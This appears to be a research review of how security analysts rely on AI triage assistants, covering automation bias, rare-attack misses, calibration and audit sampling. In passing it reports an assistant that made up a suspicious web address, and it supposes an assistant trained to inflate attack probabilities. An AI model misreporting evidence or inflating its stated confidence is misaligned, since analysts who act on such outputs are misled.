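The planted errors make both readings uncertain. The agent had recognised these attacks before Bono reversed its verdicts. The attacks it really misses are probably harder for people too, so analysts might catch fewer than 54% of them, which would favour closing the emails. But Bono made sure that the false explanations did not obviously contradict the emails, whereas the agent's real mistaken explanations might. Each analyst used the agent for only one session, so the trial did not test whether deference grows over months of mostly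 correct verdicts. Microsoft has a commercial interest in the finding that customers can safely leave emails unread.

### Rare attacks and missed targets

Attacks are much rarer in most alert queues than in Bono's trial, and people miss more targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the classic 2005 demonstration, in which Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of displays containing a target from 50% to 1% and misses rose from 7% to 30%.

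Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets became rare, the criterion shifted towards answering "nothing there" by 1.8 standard deviations on average, while discrimination did not change reliably. Shifts were larger in smaller studies, which may indicate publication bias, so the true average may be lower. Radiologists and airport screeners showed no reliable advantage over novices.

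The shift was larger when people learned after every decision whether they had been right. Caruso and colleagues suggest that this feedback mostly confirms correct "nothing there" answers, and that people therefore learn to expect nothing. Analysts seldom get feedback this quickly on the alerts they close, so the effect may be smaller in a SOC than in the laboratory.

Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, found the same effect in email security. Participants handled 300 emails in a simulated clerical job, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. Sawyer and Hancock call this a "prevalence paradox" because automation that removes most attacks makes people more likely to miss the ones that remain.

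As the phishing agent becomes more accurate, human review of its benign verdicts therefore becomes less necessary but also less reliable. Reviewing only malicious verdicts avoids this problem, since about 80% of the emails it labels malicious are attacks.

Adding a second reviewer may not reduce the number of missed incidents. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, individuals missed 51.1% of them on average. A majority vote of seven students missed more, because the typical voter was wrong about cancerous cells more often than right. Two analysts who have spent the day on the same harmless alerts could also share a bias.

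Telling people the true rate may not correct their expectations either. *Enhancing banknote authentication by guiding attention to security features* describes an older experiment by Lau and Huang, who told participants that targets would be frequent or rare, whether or not this was true. Participants' errors depended on the real frequency, not the instructions, though they may not have believed the instructions.

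### Following wrong advice

Experiments in medicine have found stronger automation bias than Bono did. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an earlier study by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
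|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

By comparison, Bono's Aware group recognised 88% of attacks when the agent was right and 54% when it was wrong. Bono had told the analysts how often the agent erred, which may have kept them more alert, but the tasks differ too much to be sure.

Relying on a machine also has benefits when it is usually right. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals in which correct advice made a right decision ten times as likely (presumably in odds). Wrong advice lowered accuracy below the unaided level. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) describes a 2021 experiment in which 865 people used a tool that detects phishing websites. Those who relied on it more were better at avoiding the sites.

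### Displayed confidence

Could a confidence level on each alert tell analysts when to rely on the assistant? Chowdhury and Tanvir note that few experiments have measured how such displays affect escalation. Rajhans (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, reports one, with 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students. Each person judged 16 simulated alerts, four with each of these displays:

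| Display | Accuracy | Time per alert | Decisions changed after reading it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 65% | 18.4 s | 12% |
| Written reason | 71% | 16.7 s | 18% |
| What would change the verdict | 78% | 21.2 s | 19% |
| Confidence and written reason | 82% | 19.1 s | 23% |

Accuracy was lowest when participants saw confidence alone, but the experiment does not show whether that was better or worse than no explanation, because participants always had one of some kind. Rajhans does not report how accurate the AI's recommendations were. If they were mostly right, a more persuasive display could raise accuracy just by making people agree with the AI more often. Each accuracy figure is based on only 96 decisions. Rajhans works for Palo Alto Networks, which sells security software.

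A confidence number can help only if it tends to be higher for right verdicts than for wrong ones. Suppose an analyst working alone is right on 70% of alerts. Assistant A is also right on 70 alerts out of 100, but it reports high confidence on 60 of the 100 and is right on 57 of those. The analyst can follow it on these 60 and judge the other 40 alone, getting 28 right, for a total of 85. Assistant B is right on 80 alerts but reports the same confidence on all of them, so the analyst can do no better than follow it every time and get 80 right, which makes B less useful than A despite its higher accuracy.

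*Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) derives this result mathematically and tests it on 110 people who had to pick the most common colour among moving dots. Participants made better decisions when the AI's confidence more clearly separated its right answers from its wrong ones. Rescaling the confidence cannot provide that separation. The best policy would change if misses were penalised more than false alarms.

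Better calibration may not change decisions much by itself. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, showed 150 people rain forecasts and asked how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. Calibration cut the forecasts' ECE from 0.089 to 0.008, but this alone was not enough to make people's plans follow the forecasts more closely. The researchers got a stronger correlation by adjusting the displayed numbers for the way people misjudge probabilities. They used a formula from prospect theory, a psychological account of decisions under risk:

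perceived probability = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

With their value of γ, 0.71, a displayed 2% feels like about 6%. To make a 2% risk feel like 2%, the system would have to display about 0.4%. This correction would be hazardous in triage because, although an analyst might respond to it correctly, the displayed figure would be five times too low for a closing rule or a colleague who took it literally. A closer match between forecasts and plans also does not prove that the plans were better.

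Older results are mixed too. According to Nizri and colleagues, Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that displaying a model's confidence helped people decide when to trust it but did not by itself improve joint decisions. Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022) found that people did better when the AI overstated its confidence, because they followed its good advice more often. In a SOC, an assistant that overstated its confidence would also make analysts follow it more often when it wrongly judged an incident benign.

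### Remedies that researchers have tested

One way to limit deference to an AI is to have people decide before they see its answer. In an experiment reported in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants gave their own answer, then saw the AI's answer, and then its explanation. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy to only 49.8%, although the researchers had told them that the AI was about 76% accurate. Explanations raised their confidence but not their accuracy. Each extra point of initial confidence cut the odds of switching to a conflicting AI answer by 42%. People who answer first may therefore reject correct advice as well as incorrect advice.

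A SOC could instead hide the verdict on a sample of the alerts that the assistant calls benign. Bono's Control group suggests that, on phishing emails, analysts would then catch 83% of the attacks that the assistant missed instead of 54%, but raise false alarms on 35% of the harmless emails instead of 14%. Hiding the verdicts would also produce labels that are independent of the assistant. Banstola and colleagues could not use their analysts' judgements to measure their assistant's accuracy, because its reasoning had influenced those judgements.

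An assistant can also give evidence without recommending a verdict. In *ContextBuddy*, Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) built an assistant that picks out the most relevant details of an alert and shows how each detail counts for or against every type of attack. They tested it on 13 people, 12 of whom had never used an intrusion detection system. Each person classified four alerts without the assistant, four with its selection of details, and four with the option of switching between the selection and the full data.

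| Condition | Accuracy | Time per alert |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 65.4% | 187 s |
| Assistant's selection only | 86.5% | 142 s |
| Selection or full data | 65.4% | 183 s |

The assistant alone got 75%, so people using its selection did better than either people or the assistant alone. But the improvement from 65.4% to 86.5% is 11 more correct answers out of 52, seven of them on one type of alert, in which harmless activity resembled an attack. Participants always did the full-data condition last, so fatigue may explain part of its poor result. Singh and colleagues did not compare the assistant with a version that stated a verdict, so the study does not show that leaving the verdict out prevents missed attacks.

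Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tried to counter the rare-target effect. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, they list several remedies that failed, including forced delays and real-time warnings about unsearched parts of the display. They had more success with "probes", known targets mixed into the task and followed by feedback. Airports similarly project images of fictitious weapons into X-rays of luggage.

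In one experiment, 32 students searched for two rare letters, and probes (planted targets) raised detection from 68.0% to 75.6% without a significant change in false alarms. In another, where every probe contained the same letter, detection of the other letter did not improve. Planted phishing emails might therefore do little to help an analyst spot stolen passwords. Probes also take time, and in these experiments they made up at least a sixth of the trials in a block.

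Epping and colleagues changed the feedback instead, in a field experiment with 290 users of a medical labelling app. Of the unlabelled blood cells in the app, 20% were cancerous. Some users got feedback on practice images with the same 20% rate, and others on practice images with a 50% rate. The balanced feedback reduced misses but increased false alarms, as a shift in criterion would.

They also asked some users for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers and corrected these with the same type of formula as Platt scaling. Correcting each person's answers separately raised individual misses to about 60% in the group with 20% feedback. But averaging nine people's corrected answers, and then correcting the average, cut misses to about 9%, compared with 28% for nine yes-or-no votes. False alarms were about 3% with the corrected average. Few SOCs could ask nine analysts about every alert,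 but the result suggests that analysts' probabilities may need calibrating as much as the assistant's.

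## Interviews, fieldwork and operating data from security teams

In the phishing trial and similar experiments, researchers knew which cases were attacks but usually watched each person for only one session. Interviews, fieldwork and operating records cover months of real work, but nobody has independently established the right answer for most of the alerts involved. These sources are therefore better evidence of how analysts use an assistant than of whether they are right to trust it.

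### Alert fatigue in practice

Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 people in seven SOCs for their 2022 paper, which predates ChatGPT. Of the 20 surveyed, 14 said their tools often raised false positives, and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming. The "99%" in the paper's title is one lead analyst's estimate of the false positive rate, and the researchers attribute most of those false positives to benign triggers. Other estimates were much lower, and one respondent said a quarter of the alerts investigated were legitimate.

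Some interviewees had lost respect for tools that raised alerts without explanation. Another said nobody had time to review a rule that fired constantly. But analysts at outsourced SOCs had a reason to escalate too much, because they feared looking incompetent if they failed to tell a customer about something.

In their May 2026 literature survey, Ndichu and colleagues list three coping habits: blanket suppression rules, skimming by severity, and relying too heavily on the tools' severity scores. They credit the list to Alahmadi and colleagues, whose findings support some of these habits better than others. In their 2022 survey, 47% of respondents said they processed alerts by severity rating. This is reasonable, but it becomes dangerous when low-severity alerts are never reviewed. The interviewees mostly described adjusting noisy rules one at a time, which is more careful than suppressing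 them in bulk.

Industry surveys give a rough idea of the backlog. *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024) quotes an estimate that as many as 67% of security incidents go unresolved. The estimate comes from Vectra AI, which sells threat-detection software and benefits if buyers think their teams are overwhelmed.

*Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019) reports interviews with eight analysts and ten managers. Of the 18, 15 said false positives were not a major issue. The paper's introduction says that none of the interviewees considered them a major issue, but its table of results implies that three did. The most common complaint was that they could not see enough of the network. Some had no complete list of the machines they were supposed to protect.

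Alahmadi and colleagues set out partly to explain this disagreement, and their distinction between false detections and benign triggers may account for some of it. An analyst who counts a benign trigger as a correct alert could have a tedious queue and still report few false positives. Tuning may also have kept false positives down, since everyone Kokulu and colleagues interviewed adjusted their rules by hand. One manager warned that he could eliminate every false positive, but only by missing some real attacks.

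### Over-reliance and explanations

Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* between January 2025 and April 2026. All 25 had used language models, and they rated five risks: hallucination, bias, declining performance over time, data leakage and over-reliance. Over-reliance got the highest rating in almost all the interviews, mainly because it could lead analysts to miss attacks.

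The practitioners named seven human factors behind it:

- Lack of expertise: junior analysts trust suggestions more than senior ones do.
- Familiarisation: constant use weakens the ability to check independently.
- Normalisation: as trust grows, people drift into accepting output uncritically.
- Time pressure: accepting the output is a shortcut.
- Burnout and fatigue: exhausted people have less energy for critical thinking.
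- Presentation: a model can give a coherent explanation for a wrong answer.
- Shared responsibility: analysts feel less accountable when an AI takes part in the decision.

One SOC manager described how skipping reviews might become normal. The tool works well, so someone skips one review, then another, until the model is making more and more of the decisions without anyone noticing.

These are the practitioners' own theories, and the interviews cannot show which factors matter most. A few people admitted that they did not always check a model's output, and others may have done the same without saying so. Analysts in the phishing trial deferred to wrong benign verdicts within a single session, which suggests that deference does not require long familiarity.

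Practitioners disagreed about whether explanations would help. Many wanted an assistant to give its reasoning and sources so that they could check its verdict. One analyst objected that citations can be unreliable, and an engineer pointed out that a model can argue persuasively for a wrong answer. Both sides may be right. A link to the original log lets an analyst check the verdict, but a fluent argument may only make it more convincing. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) cites an earlier deployment in which analysts made little use of an explanation tool and became no more accurate.

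In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026), 12 employees judged real alarms from their own SOC. They were right about 83% of the alarms but seldom gave a correct justification. A good explanation is therefore a poor substitute for a tested probability, because people can reach a correct verdict for bad reasons and give plausible reasons for a wrong one.

### The preference for false alarms

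More than half the practitioners Thurner and colleagues interviewed wanted assistants to lean towards false alarms and leave the final check to people. This makes sense if missing an attack is much worse than reviewing a false alarm. The danger is that a developer might satisfy them by training the assistant to exaggerate how likely an attack is.

Take the earlier example of 1,000 alerts, of which 800 have a 0.5% probability of being an attack, 150 have 4% and 50 have 20%. A SOC can become more cautious by lowering the probability at which it escalates:

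| Escalate at or above | Alerts escalated | Attacks among them | Share that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 10 of 20 | 20% |
| 2% | 200 | 16 of 20 | 8% |
| 0.5% | 1,000 | 20 of 20 | 2% |

Suppose the SOC keeps the 5% threshold but the assistant triples every probability, to 1.5%, 12% and 60%. It escalates the same 200 alerts as an honest assistant with a 2% threshold, but its numbers are unsafe for any other use. An analyst who sees 60% on 50 alerts will expect 30 attacks and find 10. A rule that disconnects any machine with at least a 50% probability of attack will disconnect all 50, although 40 of those alerts are harmless. If a cautious manager who doesn't know about the tripling sets the threshold at 1%, the SOC will escalate all 1,000 alerts instead of 200.

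With calibrated probabilities, a SOC can also use a different threshold for each action. One analyst told Thurner and colleagues that locking an account by mistake did no great harm, because an administrator could unlock it the next day. A SOC could therefore lock accounts at a much lower probability than the 90% used in the earlier payroll-server example.

Lowering the escalation threshold still adds to fatigue. Moving from 5% to 2% adds 150 reviews and finds up to six more attacks, which is at least 25 reviews per attack. Moving from 2% to 0.5% adds 800 reviews and finds at most four more, which is at least 200 reviews per attack. Reviewers could even catch fewer attacks with the longer queue. If they recognise 90% of the 16 attacks among 200 alerts, they catch 14.4 on average. If they review all 1,000 alerts, which contain 20 attacks, they would catch fewer than 14.4 if their recognition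 rate fell below 72%. The experiments with rare targets suggest that the rate could fall.

Better context can reduce false alarms without this trade-off. A SOC manager in the study had a model that kept flagging nightly backups as possible data theft. An assistant that could read the backup schedule would have good reason to lower the probability of theft for those alerts while staying just as cautious about other large transfers.

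### An AI companion in a university SOC

Banstola and colleagues did about 14 months of fieldwork in a university SOC. During the last four months, other analysts could use the researchers' report-drafting assistant, the Companion. The researchers compared its drafts with the final reports on 108 tickets (the SOC's case records for alerts). Six analysts took part, but three of them handled 100 of the tickets.

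The analysts reused some or all of the draft text on 91% of tickets. They kept the Companion's verdict on only 67% and its recommended action on 69%. The published counts imply this breakdown of the verdicts:

| Companion's verdict | Tickets | Analyst filed benign | Analyst filed uncertain | Analyst filed malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain | 40 | 26 | 12 | 2 |
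| Malicious | 30 | 7 | 1 | 22 |

Analysts changed 36 verdicts, 34 of them to something less alarming. They accepted all 38 benign verdicts. Those may all have been correct, but any attack the Companion missed would be among them, and nobody independently rechecked them. Even if a recheck had found no attacks, the Companion's true error rate on benign verdicts could still be as high as about 8%.

On 26 tickets, analysts deleted the Companion's statement of uncertainty before filing the report. They often had good reason to be more certain, as with the students' Cloudflare tunnels. But unless they recorded the local fact that settled the question, the next reader gets a firm verdict without the reason for it.

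The verdict on seven tickets changed from malicious to benign. The researchers consider only one of these a clear error by the Companion; the other six were judgement calls. In four of the six, the firewall had already blocked traffic that matched a malicious signature, and the analysts treated the matter as closed. The Companion was wrong about those four only if "malicious" excludes failed attacks. A SOC needs to settle that definition before it scores the confidence of the assistant or its analysts.

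#### How the analysts changed it

At first the Companion described the results of its lookups in words, and analysts used it on only three tickets in more than four weeks. They did not want to rely on text that a model might have made up. The researchers then added automatic screenshots of the pages it had consulted. Use grew, and the Companion handled 47.9% of the SOC's tickets over the last four weeks. After the change, analysts kept at least some of the screenshots on 90% of the tickets they ran through it.

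A screenshot can confirm that the Companion looked something up, but not that the result is relevant. In the one clear error, the alert included a link to an example of malware with similar behavior. The Companion looked up that malware on a reputation site and reported it as though it were on the user's machine.

Analysts sent the Companion further messages on only 17 of the 108 tickets. They preferred to rewrite its standing instructions to suit their own routines and report layouts. The median similarity between draft and final report was 98.2% when the analyst had written the instructions and 69.8% under the original ones. This does not show that the new instructions made the verdicts more accurate. When the researchers changed only the report layout in the shared instructions, the median was 94.2%, so much of the difference may be due to format. The analysts who wrote their own instructions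 may also have liked the tool more to begin with.

#### What improved

The three main users said the Companion saved them time, and the researchers put the saving at 30–50%. One user closed tickets in a median of 9.9 minutes, compared with an estimated 10–20 minutes by hand, and another in 7.6 minutes, compared with an estimated 15 or so. The third took 20.6 minutes, which is longer than that analyst's estimate for a routine ticket by hand (8 minutes) and about the same as the estimate for a complex one. Nobody timed comparable tickets without the Companion.

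Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou did make that comparison in an earlier test, described in *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*. They processed eight tickets twice, once by hand and once with an AI assistant. They report a time saving of about 40%, though the times they list give a figure of 36%. The saving varied greatly with which method they used first. The assistant cut the total time by 56% on the four tickets they had already done by hand, but by only 4% on the four where they used the assistant first. They had also built the assistant themselves, so they knew how to use it.

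Banstola and colleagues think their fieldwork eases the concern about over-trust, because analysts changed verdicts and caught mistakes. In one case, an analyst asked where a suspicious web address had come from and found that the Companion had made it up. But the conditions would encourage caution, since the SOC had not officially approved the tool, managers gave access only to experienced analysts, and those analysts chose which tickets to use it on. By the final two weeks, one of them said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." It is unknown whether that analyst would still question a suspicious web address after two years.

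### Query logs and resolution times

Larger datasets cover more people but give less detail about each decision. Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs in the SOC*, analysed 3,090 queries that 45 analysts sent to a language model over ten months. According to SC Magazine UK's *LLM Research Determines Usability in SOCs*, the analysts worked in Ireland and Canada for eSentire, which sells outsourced security monitoring. They mostly asked for help understanding evidence; for example, 31% of the queries were about what a command does. CSIRO, the Australian science agency behind the study, concludes that analysts preferred to get evidence and context for making their own decisions.

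The analysts averaged about seven queries each per month, so they used the chatbot only occasionally. The logs also cover only the questions analysts chose to ask, so they don't measure how analysts would respond to an assistant that puts a verdict on every alert. An analyst who never asks "Is this malicious?" might still defer to an answer that is already on the screen.

Bono and colleagues, all at Microsoft, studied the company's Security Copilot, an assistant that summarises incidents and suggests responses. They compared 89 organisations that adopted it in 2024 with 88 similar ones that did not, using records of 95,522 incidents. They found no significant difference in resolution time in the first two months after adoption, but in the third month the adopters resolved incidents 30% faster relative to the comparison group. That result was only just significant (p = 0.049), so the true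 reduction in resolution time could be anywhere from almost nothing to about half.

Bono and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot show Copilot caused the improvement. An organisation might buy it because its security budget had grown, and also hire more analysts. The study also does not measure accuracy. An analyst who accepts a wrong benign verdict closes the incident quickly, which would count as an improvement in these figures.

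### Tracing a missed attack to its cause

In 2013, attackers used malware to steal customers' credit card data from the American retailer Target. Its SOC in Bangalore had noticed an alarm about the malware and passed it to the SOC in Minneapolis, which did nothing. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that staff may have been sceptical of the alarm. Kokulu and colleagues say the reasons are unknown. Interviews may not settle such cases, because someone who dismissed one alert among hundreds may not remember it or know why they dismissed it.

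Records can also mislead. Suppose a SOC discovers ten missed attacks and finds that analysts closed six of them in the last two hours of a shift. Whether this suggests fatigue depends on the share of all closures that happen in those two hours. If it is 60%, because analysts rush to clear the queue before handing over, alerts closed then are no more likely to be missed attacks than any others. If it is 25%, the rate of missed attacks per closure is 4.5 times as high as during the rest of the shift, but the cause could still be something other than fatigue, such as analysts leaving the hardest alerts until last.

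These causes are hard to separate with data from a single SOC, because its staff, tools and procedures are only observed in combination. The students at the university SOC worked 10–20 hours a week, so their records provide little evidence about full-time analysts on night shifts. To isolate the effect of fatigue, a SOC would have to randomly assign similar alerts to analysts early and late in their shifts, and then have someone recheck the alerts they closed.

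## Auditing stated confidence against incident records

To check whether about 2% of the alerts an assistant rates at 2% are real attacks, a SOC has to compare the assistant's past probabilities with what the alerts turned out to be. The ground truth for this comparison is the best available record of whether each alert was a real attack, and every source of ground truth has its own errors.

### Where ground truth comes from

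The most plentiful source is the label an analyst leaves when closing an alert or incident, but analysts use these labels inconsistently. *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security* (Freitas and Gharib, 2024) describes a system that predicts whether a customer's analysts will grade an incident as a true positive, a false positive or a benign positive. In one region, 81% of the system's errors involved the benign-positive grade. Freitas and Gharib attribute this mainly to the lack of a standard definition, which makes grading inconsistent even within a single SOC.

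The assistant's verdicts can also influence the labels used to audit it. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) gave subjective labelling tasks to 410 people, some of whom saw a language model's suggestions and readily adopted them. On some labels, the model's F1 score was up to 0.56 higher when measured against the answers of people who saw its suggestions than against those of people who didn't. Security alerts are less subjective, but analysts at the university SOC accepted all 38 of their assistant's benign verdicts. If an assistant is right on 90 of 100 alerts and analysts correct only half of its ten mistakes, the record will show 95% accuracy.

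Confirmed incidents are more reliable because somebody has investigated them, but they include only discovered attacks, and some attacks take months to discover. Suppose an assistant closes 10,000 alerts in January and 20 of them are attacks. If the SOC has discovered five by the end of February and 12 by the end of July, the apparent share of attacks among the closed alerts rises from 0.05% to 0.12%, while the true share is 0.2%. Recent months will appear to have fewer missed attacks than older ones unless the SOC counts discoveries over the same period for every alert, such as the first 90 days.

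In a red-team exercise, an organisation has people attack its own systems, so it knows what they did, but the labels on the resulting alerts can still mislead. *ADR* (2026) describes a deployed system that looks for attacks involving companies' AI agents. Analysts labelled 34% of its alerts true positives, 49% false positives and 17% "true positives non-malicious", which came mostly from internal attack teams and penetration tests. The system's precision is therefore 34% or 51%, depending on whether authorised attacks count as malicious.

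Researchers who replay a recorded attack know its schedule, but they still have to work out which alerts it caused. Landauer, Skopik and Wurzenberger (2023), in *Introducing a New Alert Data Set for Multi-Step Attack Analysis*, labelled alerts using the start and end times of each attack phase. Their simulated network raised an alert about once an hour when its antivirus software tried to update, so an update alert during an attack would be labelled as part of the attack. Landauer, Skopik and Wurzenberger (2024), presenting the data at a workshop, also described matching each alert to a log entry or connection that belongs to the attack. Matching is more precise, but it depends on accurate log labels and leaves some alerts unlabelled. Tsegai and colleagues used this method for ALERT-BENCH and counted every unmatched alert as benign.

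### Misses that leave no record

If nobody reopens closed alerts, the attacks among them are never counted as errors, and the assistant's benign precision appears to be 100%. A SOC that starts checking will discover misses and look worse than one that never checks. Raw counts of missed attacks are therefore a poor way to compare SOCs or vendors.

Ranking creates a similar gap. *Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale* (Freitas, Gharib and Magenheim, 2026) describes the algorithm that orders incidents in Microsoft Defender. Users kept its default order in 97.4% of 354,403 sessions. If they start at the top and stop when time runs out, most of their labels will be for incidents the algorithm ranked as urgent, however many labels they produce.

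*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) states that every kind of failure must have some chance of being checked against the true label, or the audit can miss it permanently.

### The audit procedure

A SOC can meet that condition with five steps:

1. Record the probability before anyone knows the outcome. The log should also hold the time, the alert type and the versions of the model, prompt and calibrator, and nobody should be able to edit it afterwards.
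2. Draw a random sample of closed alerts, including those that analysts closed on the assistant's advice. Every closed alert needs a known chance of selection above zero.
3. Give reviewers the alert and the logs but not the assistant's verdict, probability or explanation. Mix in some escalated alerts, so that reviewers cannot infer the verdict from an alert's presence in the pile.
4. Weight each result by the number of closed alerts it represents.
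5. Score the results separately by alert type, customer and period.

Blind review is practical on a large scale. Freitas and colleagues had experts assess the incident queues of 1,000 organisations without seeing the algorithm's scores or rankings, though the experts judged how urgent each incident was, not whether it was an attack.

Reviewers make mistakes too, and these matter more when attacks are rare. If reviewers wrongly call 0.5% of harmless alerts attacks, 3,000 reviews will produce about 15 false "misses". If only 0.1% of the alerts are attacks, the same sample would contain about three real misses. A second reviewer should therefore check every alert that the first calls an attack. Alerts that reviewers cannot resolve need their own label, because 30 unresolved cases in 3,000 would leave 1% of the sample in doubt.

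Each type of incident needs a separate score because an average can hide poor performance on one type. In *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents for incident response, one agent missed 2.9% of attacks overall, 0.7% of password-guessing attacks, and 6.0% of attacks involving misconfigured systems.

### A weighted estimate

In this invented example, a SOC automatically closes alerts below a 2% probability of attack. It has closed 100,000 alerts and reviewed 2,300 of them, with more reviews near the threshold.

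| Stated probability of attack | Average stated | Closed | Reviewed | Attacks found | Weight | Estimated attacks | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5% | 0.1% | 90,000 | 900 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 0.11% |
| 0.5–1.5% | 1.0% | 9,000 | 900 | 9 | 10 | 90 | 1.0% |
| 1.5–2% | 1.8% | 1,000 | 500 | 20 | 2 | 40 | 4.0% |
| All | 0.2% | 100,000 | 2,300 | 30 | | 230 | 0.23% |

The weight is the number of closed alerts divided by the number reviewed. Without weights, the SOC would calculate 30/2,300, or 1.3%, which is nearly six times too high because the SOC reviewed a larger share of the riskier alerts.

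The assistant's probabilities add up to 198 attacks, reasonably close to the estimate of 230. But among the 500 reviewed alerts in the third row, the assistant predicted nine attacks and reviewers found 20. Alerts in that row have about a 4% probability of being attacks, so the SOC should stop closing them.

The total is much less certain than it looks, because a single attack found in the first row accounts for 100 of the 230 attacks. Finding one attack in 900 reviews is compatible with about 3 to 556 attacks among the 90,000 alerts. If the alerts that the assistant escalated contained another 770 attacks, its recall would be 770/1,000, or 77%, but the uncertainty in the first row alone gives a range of 53% to 85%.

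### The cost of showing that misses are rare

Suppose the SOC wants to show that fewer than 0.1% of its closed alerts are attacks. If the true rate is p, the chance that n random reviews find no attacks is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If the miss rate is p = 0.001, the chance of finding no misses falls below 5% at 2,995 reviews. Medical researchers use a shortcut called the rule of three, which *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* explains. If an event never occurs in n cases, the upper 95% limit on its rate is 3/n. So the SOC needs about 3,000 reviews without a miss to bring that limit down to 0.001. Khanna and colleagues estimate an hour per review, so this would take one analyst 75 forty-hour weeks.

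Even a good assistant would probably fail this test. If the true rate is 0.05%, half the limit, the chance of finding no attacks in 3,000 reviews is 22%. Allowing one miss raises the number of reviews needed to about 4,750, and allowing two raises it to about 6,300. If reviewers recognise only 80% of the attacks they see, the original test needs 3,750 reviews instead of 3,000.

A rate of 0.1% may also be too lenient. In a queue where 0.1% of alerts are attacks, an assistant that closes every alert has that same rate. At the supercomputing centre, about 0.008% of alerts came from successful attacks, so it would take almost 40,000 reviews without a miss to show that an assistant did better than closing everything.

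*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes, in the context of drug side effects, that the rule of three also applies to subgroups. A company that wanted the same assurance for each of ten customers would need 30,000 hours. It could pool 300 reviews from each customer, but that would show only that the average rate was low. A SOC could spread 3,000 reviews over a year, at 250 a month, but the results describe a single assistant only if its model, prompt and calibrator stay the same.

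### Cheaper samples and their biases

Risk-weighted sampling, as in the table above, concentrates reviews on the alerts most likely to be attacks. A simple random sample of 2,300 closed alerts would have included about five attacks instead of 30, and only about 23 alerts from the third row, so reviewers would probably have missed the problem near the threshold.

However, the simple sample would have estimated the total number of missed attacks about as precisely. The standard error is roughly 100 attacks with either sample, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 90,000 alerts with the lowest probabilities. Risk-weighted sampling can therefore check a closing threshold with few reviews, but it does little to find mistakes that the assistant made with high confidence.

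The bias is worse if the assistant's own probability decides which alerts to review, so an independent risk score would help. In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) tested simple rules that need no training, such as raising an alert's score when its type is rare or when several different rules fire on the same machine. Across eight datasets, a weighted combination of these rules had an average AUC of 0.92, compared with 0.72 for the alerts' severity levels. They designed it to order analysts' queues, but a SOC could also use it to choose closed alerts for review. The SOC should still review some alerts that look safe by every measure, and it must apply the sampling weights, or it will overstate the number of misses.

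Planted test attacks further reduce the number of cases needed because every case is an attack. If a SOC stages 60 independent attacks and the assistant closes none of them, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 5% on the share of such attacks it would close. This takes 60 cases instead of 3,000, but it measures only how many attacks the assistant would miss. It cannot show whether alerts with a stated 2% probability are attacks 2% of the time, because that depends on how common attacks are in the real queue.

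Planted attacks also tend to be ones the staff already know about. Elastic, which sells security software, tests language models on a staged intrusion whose malware carries the fingerprint of a standard harmless test file. Every antivirus engine flags that file, so the right answer never changes, but new malware may have no such record. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) warns that finding no problems in generated cases does not show that the real population has none. Sixty small variations on one attack would also provide little more evidence than the original attack alone.

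### Binned metrics and rare attacks

Expected calibration error (ECE) is often computed with ten equal-width bins, which puts every probability from 0 to 10% into the same bin. For the 100,000 closed alerts above, the average stated probability in that bin is 0.20% and the estimated attack rate is 0.23%. The ECE is therefore only 0.0003, even though attacks in the third row are more than twice as common as the assistant stated.

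Dividing the estimated attacks in each row by the number the assistant predicted gives ratios of 1.1, 1.0 and 2.2, so the third row had 2.2 times as many estimated attacks as the assistant predicted. These ratios are more informative than the ECE, which remains 0.0003 even with the three rows as bins because the third row holds only 1% of the alerts.

Even a ratio of 1.0 can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose the 900 reviewed alerts in the middle row consist of 600 malware alerts, one of which is an attack, and 300 sign-in alerts, eight of which are attacks. The overall attack rate is the stated 1%, but about 2.7% of the sign-in alerts are attacks, so the SOC should not be closing them under its 2% threshold.

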